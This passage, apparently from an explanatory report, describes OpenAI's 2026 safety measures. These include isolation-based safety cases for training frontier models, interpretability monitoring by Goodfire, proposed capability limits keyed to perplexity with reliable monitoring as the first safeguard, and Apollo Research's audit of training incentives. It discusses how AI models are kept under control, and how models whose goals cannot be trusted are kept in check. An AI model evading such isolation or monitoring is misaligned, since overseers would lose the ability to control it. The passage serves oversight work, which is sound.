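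By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said that it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training. It relied heavily on isolation instead, and had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. A safety case based on isolation doesn't need to establish the model's goals, as long as the isolation works.

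Evidence from inside the network plays a smaller part so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company and one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs. According to thezvi, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of them.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss per token, which is the value of the text-prediction objective. A log loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that crossed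 a limit would need proof of adequate safeguards, and for the first limit the main question would be whether developers can reliably monitor the model.

This is a sensible division of work, because a low loss is better evidence of ability than of good behaviour. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come largely from post-training, which has a different objective, so a model could become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same.

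Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Claims about training incentives are similarly hard to verify. Apollo Research will have access to selected training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and it will publish a report on incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but readers who can't see the reward or the data will have to rely on its account of what training encouraged.
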